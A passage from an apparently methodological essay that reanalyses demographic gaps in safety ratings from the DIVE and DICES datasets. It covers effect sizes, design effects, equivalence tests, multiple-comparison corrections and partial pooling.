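|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 1.33 and 1.24 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Black against White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 1.35 and 1.15 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
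| Ages 18–27 against 44 and over | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.503 | 0.01 | 1.28 and 1.27 | 0.502 | 0.01 |

If we draw one woman's rating and one man's at random, the woman's is higher about 55% of the time, with ties split evenly. Women's average rating is about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than men's (d = 0.18). The largest gap between any two ethnic groups is between Black and White raters, and there the split is 57% to 43%. For age, the split is 50.3% to 49.7%, so knowing which of two ratings came from the younger person would be practically useless for guessing which was higher.

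Dividing the difference in means by the standard deviation of the ratings, about 1.3, gives a d of 0.18 for gender, the same as the value converted from the probability of superiority. For Black and White raters, it gives 0.33, which is higher than the converted value of 0.25 because the ratings cluster at "not at all harmful", and very high scores from a minority of raters raise the mean more than they raise the probability of superiority.

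When raters judge harm to others instead of to themselves, the difference in means falls from 0.23 to 0.09 for gender and from 0.43 to 0.20 between Black and White raters. This makes sense, since raters are then all predicting the reactions of much the same public instead of reporting their own. A developer could therefore more than halve the gender gap by rewording the question, without changing the images or the raters.

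Some raters may have mixed up the two questions. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that White women's comments often justified a harm score by the image's effect on other people. If women were thinking of other people when they answered the personal question, that would help explain why their average rises by only 0.25 on the second question, while men's rises by 0.39. The evidence is thin, because only 8.4% of ratings came with a comment. The groups also differed in how much they used the ends of the scale, which could produce part of a gap even if their judgements were the same.

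### What fifty ratings from one person are worth

DIVE has 31,980 ratings but only 637 raters, and a severe rater tends to be severe fifty times. Suppose each rating has variance σ², and any two ratings from the same person have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of m ratings is then m variances of σ² plus m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the person's average:

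variance of the average = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the ratings were independent, ρ would be zero and only σ²/m would remain. The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which repeated ratings inflate the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the formula to Kish's 1965 work on survey samples and notes that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect.

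With 50 ratings per person and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. DIVE's 31,980 ratings then carry as much information about group averages as one rating from each of 2,960 people, and intervals should be about 3.3 times as wide as those calculated as if the ratings were independent.

The assumed correlation between one person's ratings is realistic. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* fits a multilevel model to DIVE's personal harm scores. The estimated variance is 0.36 between raters, 0.33 between images, 0.05 between topics and 0.97 for the residual, a total of 1.71. One person's ratings of two images on different topics share only the rater variance, so their correlation is 0.36 / 1.71 = 0.21.

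More ratings per person would add very little. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, fifty ratings from one rater carry as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and five hundred would carry as much as 4.96. The limit is 1/ρ, which is 5 here. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives the same limit for repeated answers from language models. The problem is worse there, and on one benchmark ten answers were equivalent to between one and two independent ones. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about three people's ratings of emojis chosen by AI systems. Removing one person could change which system ranked first, and only more annotators would make the result reliable.

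For DIVE's gender gap we can calculate the standard error directly. Without the rater in Mexico, the dataset has 313 women and 323 men, with about 16,000 ratings from each group. The differences between images largely cancel out, because both groups rated the same ones:

standard error² = 0.36 × (1/313 + 1/323) + 0.97 × (1/16,000 + 1/16,000)

The standard error is 0.049, and 95% of its square comes from the first term, which depends on the number of raters. The gap of 0.23 therefore has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.33. Treating every rating as independent would give an interval from 0.20 to 0.26. The multilevel model, which also adjusts for age and ethnicity, estimates a gap of 0.25 with an interval from 0.15 to 0.34. It uses only the 593 raters whose country of birth the researchers could classify.

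Researchers can also use clustered standard errors, which don't require a full multilevel model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains the method for test questions in related groups, and the method works equally well for ratings grouped by rater. For every pair of scores in the same cluster, the analyst multiplies their deviations from the overall mean and adds the products to the usual variance formula. If one person's scores are nearly all above average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The products cancel out when a person's scores are unrelated to each other, so the standard error doesn't change.

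The design effect of 10.8 applies only to comparisons between groups of raters, not to comparisons between two kinds of image that the same raters scored.

### Do DIVE's tests allow for repeated ratings?

Rastogi and colleagues compared women and men with a modified Mann-Whitney test, described in Appendix B. They split the ratings by the rater's age group and ethnicity and by the image's topic, so that a young Black woman's rating, for example, is compared with young Black men's ratings on the same topic. Within each subset they calculated the Mann-Whitney statistic. Dividing this statistic by the number of possible pairs gives the probability of superiority. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to subsets with more ratings.

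That procedure doesn't identify which ratings came from the same person. The appendix doesn't describe any adjustment for repeated ratings or explain how the researchers calculated the p-values. They may have used a method that keeps each person's ratings together, such as shuffling gender labels among raters rather than among individual ratings, but nothing in the paper indicates that they did.

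Allowing for repeated ratings doesn't change the conclusion for the two larger gaps on the personal question. The gender gap is still 4.7 standard errors from zero, and the gap between Black and White raters (123 and 128 people) is about 5.5. The evidence for a gender gap in harm to others is weaker. If raters vary as much on that question as on the personal one, the difference of 0.09 is only 1.8 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.07 instead of the reported value below 0.01.

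The age result is stranger. Each age group supplied about 10,660 ratings. Even if each rating had come from a different person, an ordinary rank-sum test with a probability of 0.503 would give a p-value of about 0.4. A p-value below 0.01 would require more than 100,000 independent ratings per group.

The reported p-value isn't for that pair of groups, which is part of the answer. For age and ethnicity, the study used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which extends the rank-sum test to three or more groups, to check whether any of the groups differed. The 0.503 only illustrates the largest difference. But if the largest difference is that small, an ordinary Kruskal-Wallis test would not be significant either.

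The modification may explain the rest. If the modified test adds up differences within topics and ethnic groups regardless of their direction, it could detect that younger raters are harsher on some images and milder on others, even though this averages out to almost nothing. The youngest raters did flag more images for social bias than older raters, which gives this explanation some support. But the calculation could instead overstate the evidence, and the paper doesn't describe the Kruskal-Wallis modification in enough detail to tell. In the multilevel model, the youngest raters score 0.01 higher than the middle group and the oldest 0.02 lower, with intervals of more than 0.1 on either side. The average age difference in DIVE is probably not significant, although it is usually treated as a textbook example of a significant but tiny result.

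### What counts as small

Jacob Cohen, after whom d is named, proposed the best-known labels in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988), where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. His example of a small difference was the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls. He offered the labels for planning studies when nothing better was available, but many researchers now use them to judge results. DIVE's gender gap is just below Cohen's value for a small difference, and the gap between Black and White raters is just above it.

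David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019) that Cohen's labels lead psychologists to dismiss effects that matter. They proposed calling a correlation r of 0.05 very small, 0.1 small, 0.2 medium and 0.3 large. For two groups of equal size, r = d / √(d² + 4), so their medium effect is a d of 0.41. DIVE's gaps convert to correlations of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.005, and the first two are again close to small.

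Their more important argument is that an effect that barely shows in a single event can have large consequences if it acts in the same direction thousands of times. DIVE illustrates this. A single rating reflects the image, the rater's passing reaction, and the rater's general severity. Averaged over many images, the first two largely cancel out, leaving severity. In the multilevel model that adjusts for demographics, severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of only 0.57. On that scale, the gender gap of 0.25 is 0.44 standard deviations, and the gap of 0.45 between Black and White raters is 0.78, close to what Cohen called large.

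d can legitimately be calculated with either the spread of single ratings or the spread between people, depending on its purpose. If we want to know how much two single scores are likely to differ, d should use the spread of single ratings. If a company appoints a permanent panel whose scores will decide thousands of cases, the spread between people is more relevant. The same gap can look small or large depending on which standard deviation is used, so readers can't interpret d properly if a study doesn't report which one it used.

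However, repetition makes a small gap important only if the gap is real, goes in the same direction each time and contributes to the same outcome. Random errors also occur thousands of times, but they cancel out. Present evidence doesn't establish that DIVE's age gap is real.

### The smallest effect of interest

General labels don't show whether a gap matters for a particular decision. It is better to choose the smallest effect of interest, the smallest gap that would change the decision, before looking at the data. Suppose a developer hides images whose average harm score exceeds 2. The developer can shift the scores in an older dataset by various amounts and count how many images cross that cutoff. If a shift of 0.1 moves almost none across and a shift of 0.2 moves too many to accept, the smallest effect of interest is between 0.1 and 0.2.

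An equivalence test then checks whether the gap is smaller than the chosen limit in both directions. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a large p-value may only mean that the study was too small. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. With a limit of 0.1, one tests the assumption that the true gap is −0.1 or lower, and the other tests the assumption that it is 0.1 or higher. If researchers can reject both assumptions at the 5% level, they can conclude that the gap lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

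For DIVE's youngest and oldest raters, the difference in means is 0.01 and the standard error, allowing for repeated ratings, is 0.06. The difference is (0.01 + 0.1) / 0.06 = 1.8 standard errors above the lower limit of −0.1, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03. It is (0.1 − 0.01) / 0.06 = 1.5 standard errors below the upper limit of 0.1, which gives a p-value of 0.07. The second test fails, so the data do not establish equivalence within 0.1 points. With a limit of 0.2, both tests pass easily.

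Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the limits gives the same answer. It is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end. The interval can also show that a gap is larger than the limit. The limits in this table are only examples:

| Harm to you | Gap | 90% interval | Limit of 0.1 | Limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.31 | Gap is larger | Undecided |
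| Black against White raters | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | Gap is larger | Gap is larger |
| Ages 18–27 against 44 and over | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 | Undecided | Gap is smaller |

Researchers should fix the limit in advance, because someone who wanted to call the age gap negligible could otherwise pick 0.2 after seeing the results. Treating repeated ratings as independent would also distort the test. It would shrink the standard error for age from 0.06 to 0.018 and make the gap look safely smaller than 0.1. This kind of error usually produces false differences, but here it would produce a false claim of agreement.

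Jones (2021), in *Height shows no clear association with self-serving beliefs about wealth redistribution*, applied a Bayesian version of this approach to a five-point survey question. An earlier analysis had found that taller Europeans were slightly less favourable to redistribution, a small but significant effect. Jones reanalysed answers from 27,018 people with an ordinal model and treated any change of up to 5% in the odds of a higher answer as practically zero. An extra nine centimetres of height lowered the odds by an estimated 8%, but the interval ran from a 20% decrease to a 4% increase. Because this interval included both negligible and larger effects, Jones judged the evidence inconclusive.

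That interval is several times wider than expected with so many people, possibly because Jones used a fast approximate method to fit the model. The study is more useful as an illustration of the procedure than as evidence about height. It shows that an effect can be significantly different from zero in one analysis even though no one has shown that it is large enough to matter.

### Small gaps at a threshold

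Safety decisions often depend on extreme judgements, and a small shift in the average can have a larger relative effect on how common these are. Suppose a platform acts on judgements above a cut-off that 5% of group A's judgements exceed. If the judgements are normally distributed, that cut-off is 1.645 standard deviations above group A's mean. If group B's distribution has the same shape but sits 0.2 standard deviations higher, the cut-off is only 1.445 standard deviations above its mean, and 7.4% of its judgements exceed it, about one and a half times group A's share.

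| Group A above the cut-off | Group B, with d = 0.2 | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.9% | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| 5% | 7.4% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 | 0.09 |

The ratio grows as the cut-off becomes more extreme, while the difference in percentage points shrinks. A report that gives only the ratio can make a small difference in a rare event seem large, so it should give both shares. With the values of d from DIVE, a 5% share among men would correspond to 7.1% among women, 5% among White raters to 8.1% among Black raters, and 5% among the oldest raters to 5.1% among the youngest.

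These figures hold only if both groups' judgements are normally distributed with the same spread. If group B had the same average as group A but a standard deviation 10% larger, 6.7% of its judgements would exceed the 5% cut-off. A slightly larger spread can therefore raise the share above the cut-off almost as much as an average that is 0.2 standard deviations higher. When the ratings are available, counting how many in each group exceed the cut-off is safer than calculating the share from d.

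Rastogi and colleagues used a simulation to test the effect on decisions about whole images. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, about as many as in a typical safety check, and called the image unsafe if the average exceeded a threshold. They did this 100 times and kept the images on which the two sides disagreed in the same direction in at least half of the runs. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each category of harm. There were 250 violent, 300 sexually explicit and 450 biased images, so a modest gap in averages changed the decision on a few per cent of them.

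Differences in average scores predicted some of these decisions poorly. The South Asian, Latinx and Black rater groups each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the other raters passed, yet Latinx raters' average personal harm score was 0.90, below the overall mean and the averages for women and for Black raters. A group can give lower harm scores on average and still object to particular images that others accept.

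The counts for ethnic groups call for some caution because each image has only about six ratings from any one ethnic group. Drawing five of them 100 times mostly reuses the same people's ratings. If two of the six happen to be severe, the image will repeatedly appear on the group's list. Running the same simulation on randomly formed groups of equal size would show how many images appear on such lists by chance.

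Results also depend strongly on how "unsafe" is defined. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* sorts raters into four groups by the cultural values typical of their country, and looks for items that a majority in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. It finds that 123 of the 887 images in DIVE (13.9%) fit this description when any score above zero counts as unsafe and the required probability is 0.5. Across the datasets analyzed, the rate is roughly 10%, but it falls to about 3% if the required probability rises to 0.7.

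## Chatbot safety ratings by race, gender and age, and the cost of testing many groups

DIVE has enough raters to estimate the gap between women and men fairly precisely. Few studies can estimate gaps that precisely once they split their raters by both race and gender. Each split leaves fewer raters in each group, which makes real gaps easier to miss. It also adds comparisons, so some gaps will look real by chance. DICES, a collection of chatbot safety ratings that several teams have reanalysed, has both problems.

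*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of ratings. The smaller, DICES-350, covers 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The team hired 123 raters in the United States, and every rater judged every conversation on 16 criteria covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. In the reanalyses, a conversation counts as unsafe for a rater if that rater marked it "unsafe" on any criterion.

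Aroyo and colleagues planned to recruit ten people for each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, but did not balance ethnicity against gender. After they removed 19 raters for careless work, the ten race-gender groups ranged from 4 multiracial women to 16 Black women and 16 White women. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) removed only 11 of the original raters, which left 112, or about 11 per group.

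### What eleven raters can detect

Suppose we compare two groups of 11 people on the share of conversations that each person calls unsafe. In standard deviations of these shares, the standard error of the gap between the group averages is √(1/11 + 1/11) = 0.43. With 22 people, an observed gap is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided t-test if it is at least 2.09 standard errors. For an 80% chance of observing a gap that large, the true gap must be about 2.95 standard errors, or 1.26 standard deviations.

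Comparing one group of 11 with the other 101 raters lowers the standard error somewhat, to 0.32, so the study can detect a gap of 0.9 with 80% power.

These are very large gaps, as a comparison with DIVE's gaps on the same scale shows.

| True gap, in standard deviations between raters | Power with 11 raters per group | Raters per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7% | 394 |
| 0.44 (women and men in DIVE) | 17% | 82 |
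| 0.78 (Black and White raters in DIVE) | 41% | 27 |
| 1.26 | 80% | 11 |

Low power also distorts the gaps that reach significance. With 11 raters per group, an observed gap has to exceed 0.89 standard deviations to be significant. If the true gap is 0.44, every significant estimate is therefore either at least twice the true size or in the wrong direction.

### Did GPT-4 agree more with some groups?

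Movva and colleagues asked several language models to rate the same conversations. GPT-4's ratings, reduced to safe or unsafe, correlated at 0.59 with the share of people who called each conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. They then correlated GPT-4's ratings with the average rating of each race-gender group, to see whether its ratings matched some groups' ratings more closely than others'.

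Movva and colleagues shuffled the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times and recalculated the correlations each time to see how much they vary between random groups of the same size. For all ten real groups, the correlation fell within the middle 99% of that group's shuffled range, even though the test was fairly lenient. Using 99% for ten tests allows up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with the usual 5%. The researchers concluded that DICES is too small to settle whether GPT-4 treats the groups alike.

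They support this with the width of the ranges, such as 0.44 to 0.64 for Latinx women. They call this range a confidence interval, but it describes random groups and isn't centred on the correlation for Latinx women. Its width still indicates the test's power. A half-width of 0.10 implies a standard error of about 0.04, so a group's true correlation would have to differ from that of a random group by about 0.13 for the test to detect the difference 80% of the time. The test would often miss smaller disparities, so the conclusion holds. Estimating the size of a disparity would require an interval around each group's own correlation, which they could get, for instance, by resampling the group's members.

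Movva and colleagues also make a weaker argument, that if race and gender predicted agreement with GPT-4, individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 should vary less within groups than across all raters. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all raters and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the ten groups. However, a gap of half a standard deviation between two equal groups makes the overall spread only 3% larger than the spread within them. A standard deviation estimated from 11 people is also uncertain by about 22%, so the standard deviations of ten samples from a single population would typically vary at least as much as these do. The figures show that people within a group differ a lot in how closely they agree with GPT-4, but they can't rule out a moderate difference between groups.

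Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because if the members of a group disagree with each other, their average is noisy and correlates less with anything, including GPT-4's ratings. Shuffling the labels accounts for group size but not for disagreement within the group.

Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe. Its predictions were essentially unrelated to the actual differences, perhaps partly because those differences are so noisy. If about 24 people in each group rate a conversation and a third of them call it unsafe, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 14 percentage points. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

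### How false positives accumulate

In one DICES conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2024) reports that 70% of 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. An ordinary test comparing the two shares gives a p-value of about 0.02.

Even if Black and White raters did not differ on any of the 350 conversations, we would expect about seven to have a p-value that low. Homan and colleagues present the conversation only as an illustration, and the history of lynching is a good reason to expect this gap. If a researcher had no such reason and searched all 350 conversations for the largest gap, its p-value would overstate the evidence for a real difference.

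If there are no real gaps, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. For m independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^m

If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and 88% for 41. The expected number of false positives is 0.05 times the number of tests, or about two in 41, whether or not the tests are independent. Subgroup tests usually aren't independent, because a young Black woman's ratings count towards the results for women, for Black raters and for young raters. A few unusual raters can therefore produce several false positives at once.

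### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose a study tests ten groups and gets these invented p-values, sorted from smallest to largest. The other columns show each correction method's threshold.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
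| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0310 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0480 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.17 or more | 0.005 | up to 0.0500 | up to 0.050 |

Without correction, six results are significant.

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.005 for each of the ten tests. Only the smallest p-value meets this threshold. If each test has a 0.5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one among the ten is at most 5%, however the tests are related.

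Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10. If it passes, the next is compared with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on until one fails. Here the first two pass and the third fails, so there are two findings. The thresholds can rise because any result accepted before the first false positive is a real gap, which leaves fewer comparisons that could be false positives. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never yields fewer findings, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except simplicity.

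The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The analyst finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Here that is the fourth p-value, 0.019, which is below its threshold of 0.020, so the method accepts four results. They include the third, even though its p-value of 0.016 is above its own threshold of 0.015. The reasoning is that if none of the ten gaps were real, we would expect 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 p-values of 0.019 or less. The study found four, so roughly 0.19/4, or just under 5%, of them should be false.

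The guarantee applies to independent tests and to some kinds of positively related tests. Overlapping subgroups may not qualify.

The results of all these methods depend on which tests the analyst counts as one family. If the ten tests belonged to a study with 31 more, all with p-values above 0.05, the smallest p-value would need to be below 0.05/41 = 0.0012, and no result would pass under any of the three methods. A larger family can also make the Benjamini-Hochberg method more lenient. If the study had instead included ten other tests with extremely small p-values, those would take the first ten ranks, and five of the original ten results would pass instead of four. An analyst could therefore make a doubtful result pass by adding tests of obvious differences to the family.

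The family of comparisons should match the claim. If researchers announce in advance that they will compare Black and White raters, that comparison can be a family by itself. If they examine every combination of age, ethnicity and gender and report the ones that stand out, the family is every combination they examined, including those they did not report.

### Agreement within groups and across them

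Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, tested whether members of a group agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Their Group Association Index is

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Agreement within the group is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level. Agreement with outsiders is measured similarly, but by pairing each member with people outside the group. An index of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they do with outsiders. They agree with each other more than with outsiders when the index is above 1, and less when it is below 1.

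Agreement on safety is low, around 0.2 on this scale, so small changes in agreement have large effects on the index. If agreement with outsiders is 0.24, raising agreement within the group from 0.24 to 0.26 moves the index from 1.00 to 1.08.

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the index by shuffling demographic profiles among raters while keeping each person's ratings together, which accounts for the repeated ratings that caused problems in DIVE. But they calculate the p-value by counting only the shuffles that are more extreme than the real result on the same side. This p-value cannot exceed about 0.5, and when there is no real effect it falls below 0.05 about 10% of the time, twice as often as it should.

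They computed the index for 20 groups in DICES-350. Six had a p-value below 0.05, but only one, White men, remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, with an index of 1.26. Chance alone would produce about two results below 0.05 with this kind of p-value, so some of the six are probably real, but it's hard to know which ones.

Group size strongly affected which results were significant. The most extreme index in the table, 0.31 for multiracial women, wasn't significant because there were only four of them. The index for the 16 Black women was 1.13, much closer to 1, but it was significant before correction.

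The result for a group can also depend on the measure of agreement. White raters agreed with each other slightly less than expected when agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, but more than expected (p < 0.05) when it was measured as the average share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The two measures treat common answers differently, and White men often chose "safe". The full table contains 140 tests, because it reports six measures of agreement and the index itself for each of 20 groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues deserve credit for printing all of them and marking which results were significant before and after correction.

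They also propose summarising each demographic category by the highest index among its groups, as a guide to whom to recruit. This favours small groups, because their estimates vary most and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. In D3, a second dataset with about 4,300 raters of social media posts, the highest index for gender was 2.17, for a group of 41 people who were neither men nor women. Their ratings were spread over thousands of posts, so few of them can have rated the same ones. The text describes this result as significant after correction, but the table marks it as significant only before correction. Recruiting more such raters makes sense either way, because 41 people are too few to learn much about the group.

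### Forty-one tests in DIVE

Rastogi and colleagues calculated the same index for DIVE, using the higher of each rater's two harm scores. Their table covers single characteristics and every pair of characteristics.

| Groups | Tests | Below 0.05 before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age or ethnicity alone | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Age and ethnicity | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Ethnicity and gender | 10 | 4 | 0 |
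| Gender and age | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 12 | 3 |

The three remaining results are for Black raters (1.12), Black raters aged 28 to 43 (1.29) and Black raters aged 18 to 27 (1.38). The two younger groups make up about two thirds of all the Black raters, so the three results amount to one finding, that younger Black raters agree with each other more than with everyone else. The index for Black raters aged 44 and over was 1.06 and not significant, but that doesn't establish an age difference among Black raters, since nobody tested the younger and older groups against each other.

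For Black raters as a whole, the high index comes mostly from low agreement with raters outside the group (0.23), which was significant after correction. Their agreement with each other (0.26) was not unusual. The paper's text mistakenly describes agreement with outsiders as high and agreement within the group as low.

Rastogi and colleagues report stars instead of individual p-values, so readers can't check how the correction worked. They also don't say which tests formed the family. If it was all 41, the third-smallest p-value must be at or below 0.0037, and the twelfth must lie between 0.015 and 0.05. The four results for ethnicity and gender concern Black, White, South Asian and East Asian women. All four might have survived if the ten tests of ethnicity and gender had been their own family, since the largest of the four p-values would only have needed to be 0.02 or less.

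It is also odd that all 12 stars are on values above 1. East Asian women have a star for an index of 1.05, but among raters aged 44 and over, neither the East Asian nor the Latinx group has one for an index of 0.83. Those two groups are smaller, but not by enough to explain this. The test may have been only for unusually high values. If so, we would expect about two of the 12 stars by chance.

### Partial pooling instead of correction

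Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012) that the problem mostly goes away in a multilevel model. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons leave each estimate unchanged and require stronger evidence. A multilevel model instead treats the true group effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly if the group is small. This is called partial pooling.

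Let s be the standard error of a group's own estimate and τ the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. If both distributions are normal, the pooled estimate is

pooled deviation = τ² / (τ² + s²) × the group's observed deviation from the average

A group of 11 raters might average 0.6 standard deviations above the overall average, with a standard error of 1/√11 = 0.30. If true group effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.091) = 0.31, and the pooled estimate is 0.18 standard deviations above the overall average.

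| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment, 11 raters | 0.60 | 0.01 to 1.19 |
| Bonferroni for ten groups, 11 raters | 0.60 | −0.25 to 1.45 |
| Partial pooling, 11 raters | 0.18 | −0.14 to 0.51 |
| Partial pooling, 110 raters | 0.49 | 0.32 to 0.66 |

Bonferroni's method widens the interval, while partial pooling narrows it and shifts it towards zero. I think the pooled estimate is more useful for deciding what to do about a group.

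 It also counteracts the exaggeration described earlier, because the estimates that stand out most in small groups are the ones it shrinks most.

How strict partial pooling is depends on τ, which the model estimates from the data. When τ is 0.2, the interval for a group of 11 excludes zero only if the observed deviation is above 1.07, a stricter limit than Bonferroni's 0.85 or the unadjusted 0.59. When τ is 0.6, the partial pooling limit falls to 0.66, because a large gap is more plausible under the model when the other groups also differ widely.

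But ten groups of 11 give a poor estimate of τ. If the true τ² is 0.04, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, so the estimate could easily be zero even though the groups differ.

### Race and gender in 101,286 annotations

Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian multilevel models to the two DICES datasets combined, which contain 101,286 annotations of 1,340 conversations by about 250 raters in the United States and India. The models are ordered probits with the categories safe, unsure and unsafe, and with a separate deviation for each rater and each conversation.

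The models partially pool raters and conversations but not demographic groups, which differs somewhat from what Gelman, Hill and Yajima recommend. Race, gender, age and their combinations have ordinary coefficients, with only weak prior assumptions to limit extreme values. A Bayesian multilevel model built this way can still offer little protection against false findings about groups.

The main question was whether the difference between women's and men's ratings varies by race, which would be an intersectional effect. For each of the other racial groups, the table shows that difference minus the difference among White raters, on the latent scale. A positive value means that, relative to men of the same race, women in that group lean more towards "unsafe" than White women do.

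| Race or ethnicity | Raters | Departure from the gender difference among White raters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 24 | −0.78 | −1.46 to −0.13 |
| South Asian | 46 | 0.50 | −0.07 to 1.08 |
| Black | 30 | −0.24 | −0.95 to 0.45 |
| Latinx | 36 | −0.10 | −0.72 to 0.54 |
| Multiracial | 11 | −0.02 | −1.01 to 0.99 |
| Indigenous | 10 | 0.05 | −1.12 to 1.23 |

The estimate for White women is 0.20 above that for White men, so the estimate for East Asian women is 0.58 below that for East Asian men. Homan and colleagues describe strong effects for both East Asian and South Asian women, but the interval for South Asian women includes zero. Most of the South Asian raters lived in India, so the South Asian category also mixes ethnicity with country.

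With only about 250 raters, the intervals are very wide. The interval for East Asian women ranges from a small effect to a very large one.

The main model has 21 coefficients for how the effects of being a woman and of age vary by race. Two of their intervals exclude zero, one for East Asian women and one for a curved age trend among seven people whose race is listed as "Other". About one would be expected to exclude zero by chance, so the evidence for East Asian women is suggestive at best. In DICES-350, the nine Asian women had an index of 0.54, meaning they agreed with each other much less than with outsiders, although this result was not significant after correction. When members of a group disagree this much, the group's average describes few of them well.

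Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) stated the result more strikingly in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, an earlier version of the study, where they wrote that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate conversations as unsafe. That figure comes from raising e to the power of the coefficient, −0.77, which gives 0.465. This calculation gives an odds ratio in a logistic model but not in a probit model. The coefficient also compares two gender differences rather than East Asian women with White men.

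Both versions also highlight an effect of education among Indigenous raters. Those with no education beyond high school were supposedly 3.12 times more likely than White raters to call content unsafe, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and there were only ten Indigenous raters across all education levels. This figure came from the same calculation, so it isn't an odds ratio either.

### Did the intersectional model predict better?

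Homan and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted a rating that had been left out. The score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to the actual ratings, so higher is better. The simpler model, without intersections, scored −47,374, and the intersectional model scored −47,349. Spread over all the ratings, this 25-point difference raises the typical probability of the actual rating by about 0.03%. The researchers say that the two models predict about equally well.

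A model with no demographic information scored far worse, at −56,412, but this is probably not strong evidence that demographics matter. Forty-four of the 252 raters did not report their race, and software normally drops such people from any model that uses race. The total is 16% closer to zero in the demographic models, about what we would expect from leaving out those 44 raters.

The near tie between the other two models is weak evidence against intersectional effects. Each rater has hundreds of ratings, so the model can already estimate how severely a person rates when it predicts one more. Adding race and gender can hardly improve that prediction, even if groups differ. A better test would leave out all the ratings from some raters and predict them from those raters' demographics and the conversations.

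### When a small group really is different

Corrections for multiple testing and partial pooling can both hide a real effect. Suppose a group of 11 raters differs from the other 101 by 0.9 standard deviations. A single planned test has 80% power to detect the difference. With Bonferroni's correction, power falls to 49% for ten tests and about 32% for 41. The smallest groups lose most because they already had the least power. Adding groups to make a study more inclusive can therefore make it harder to show that any one of them rates differently.

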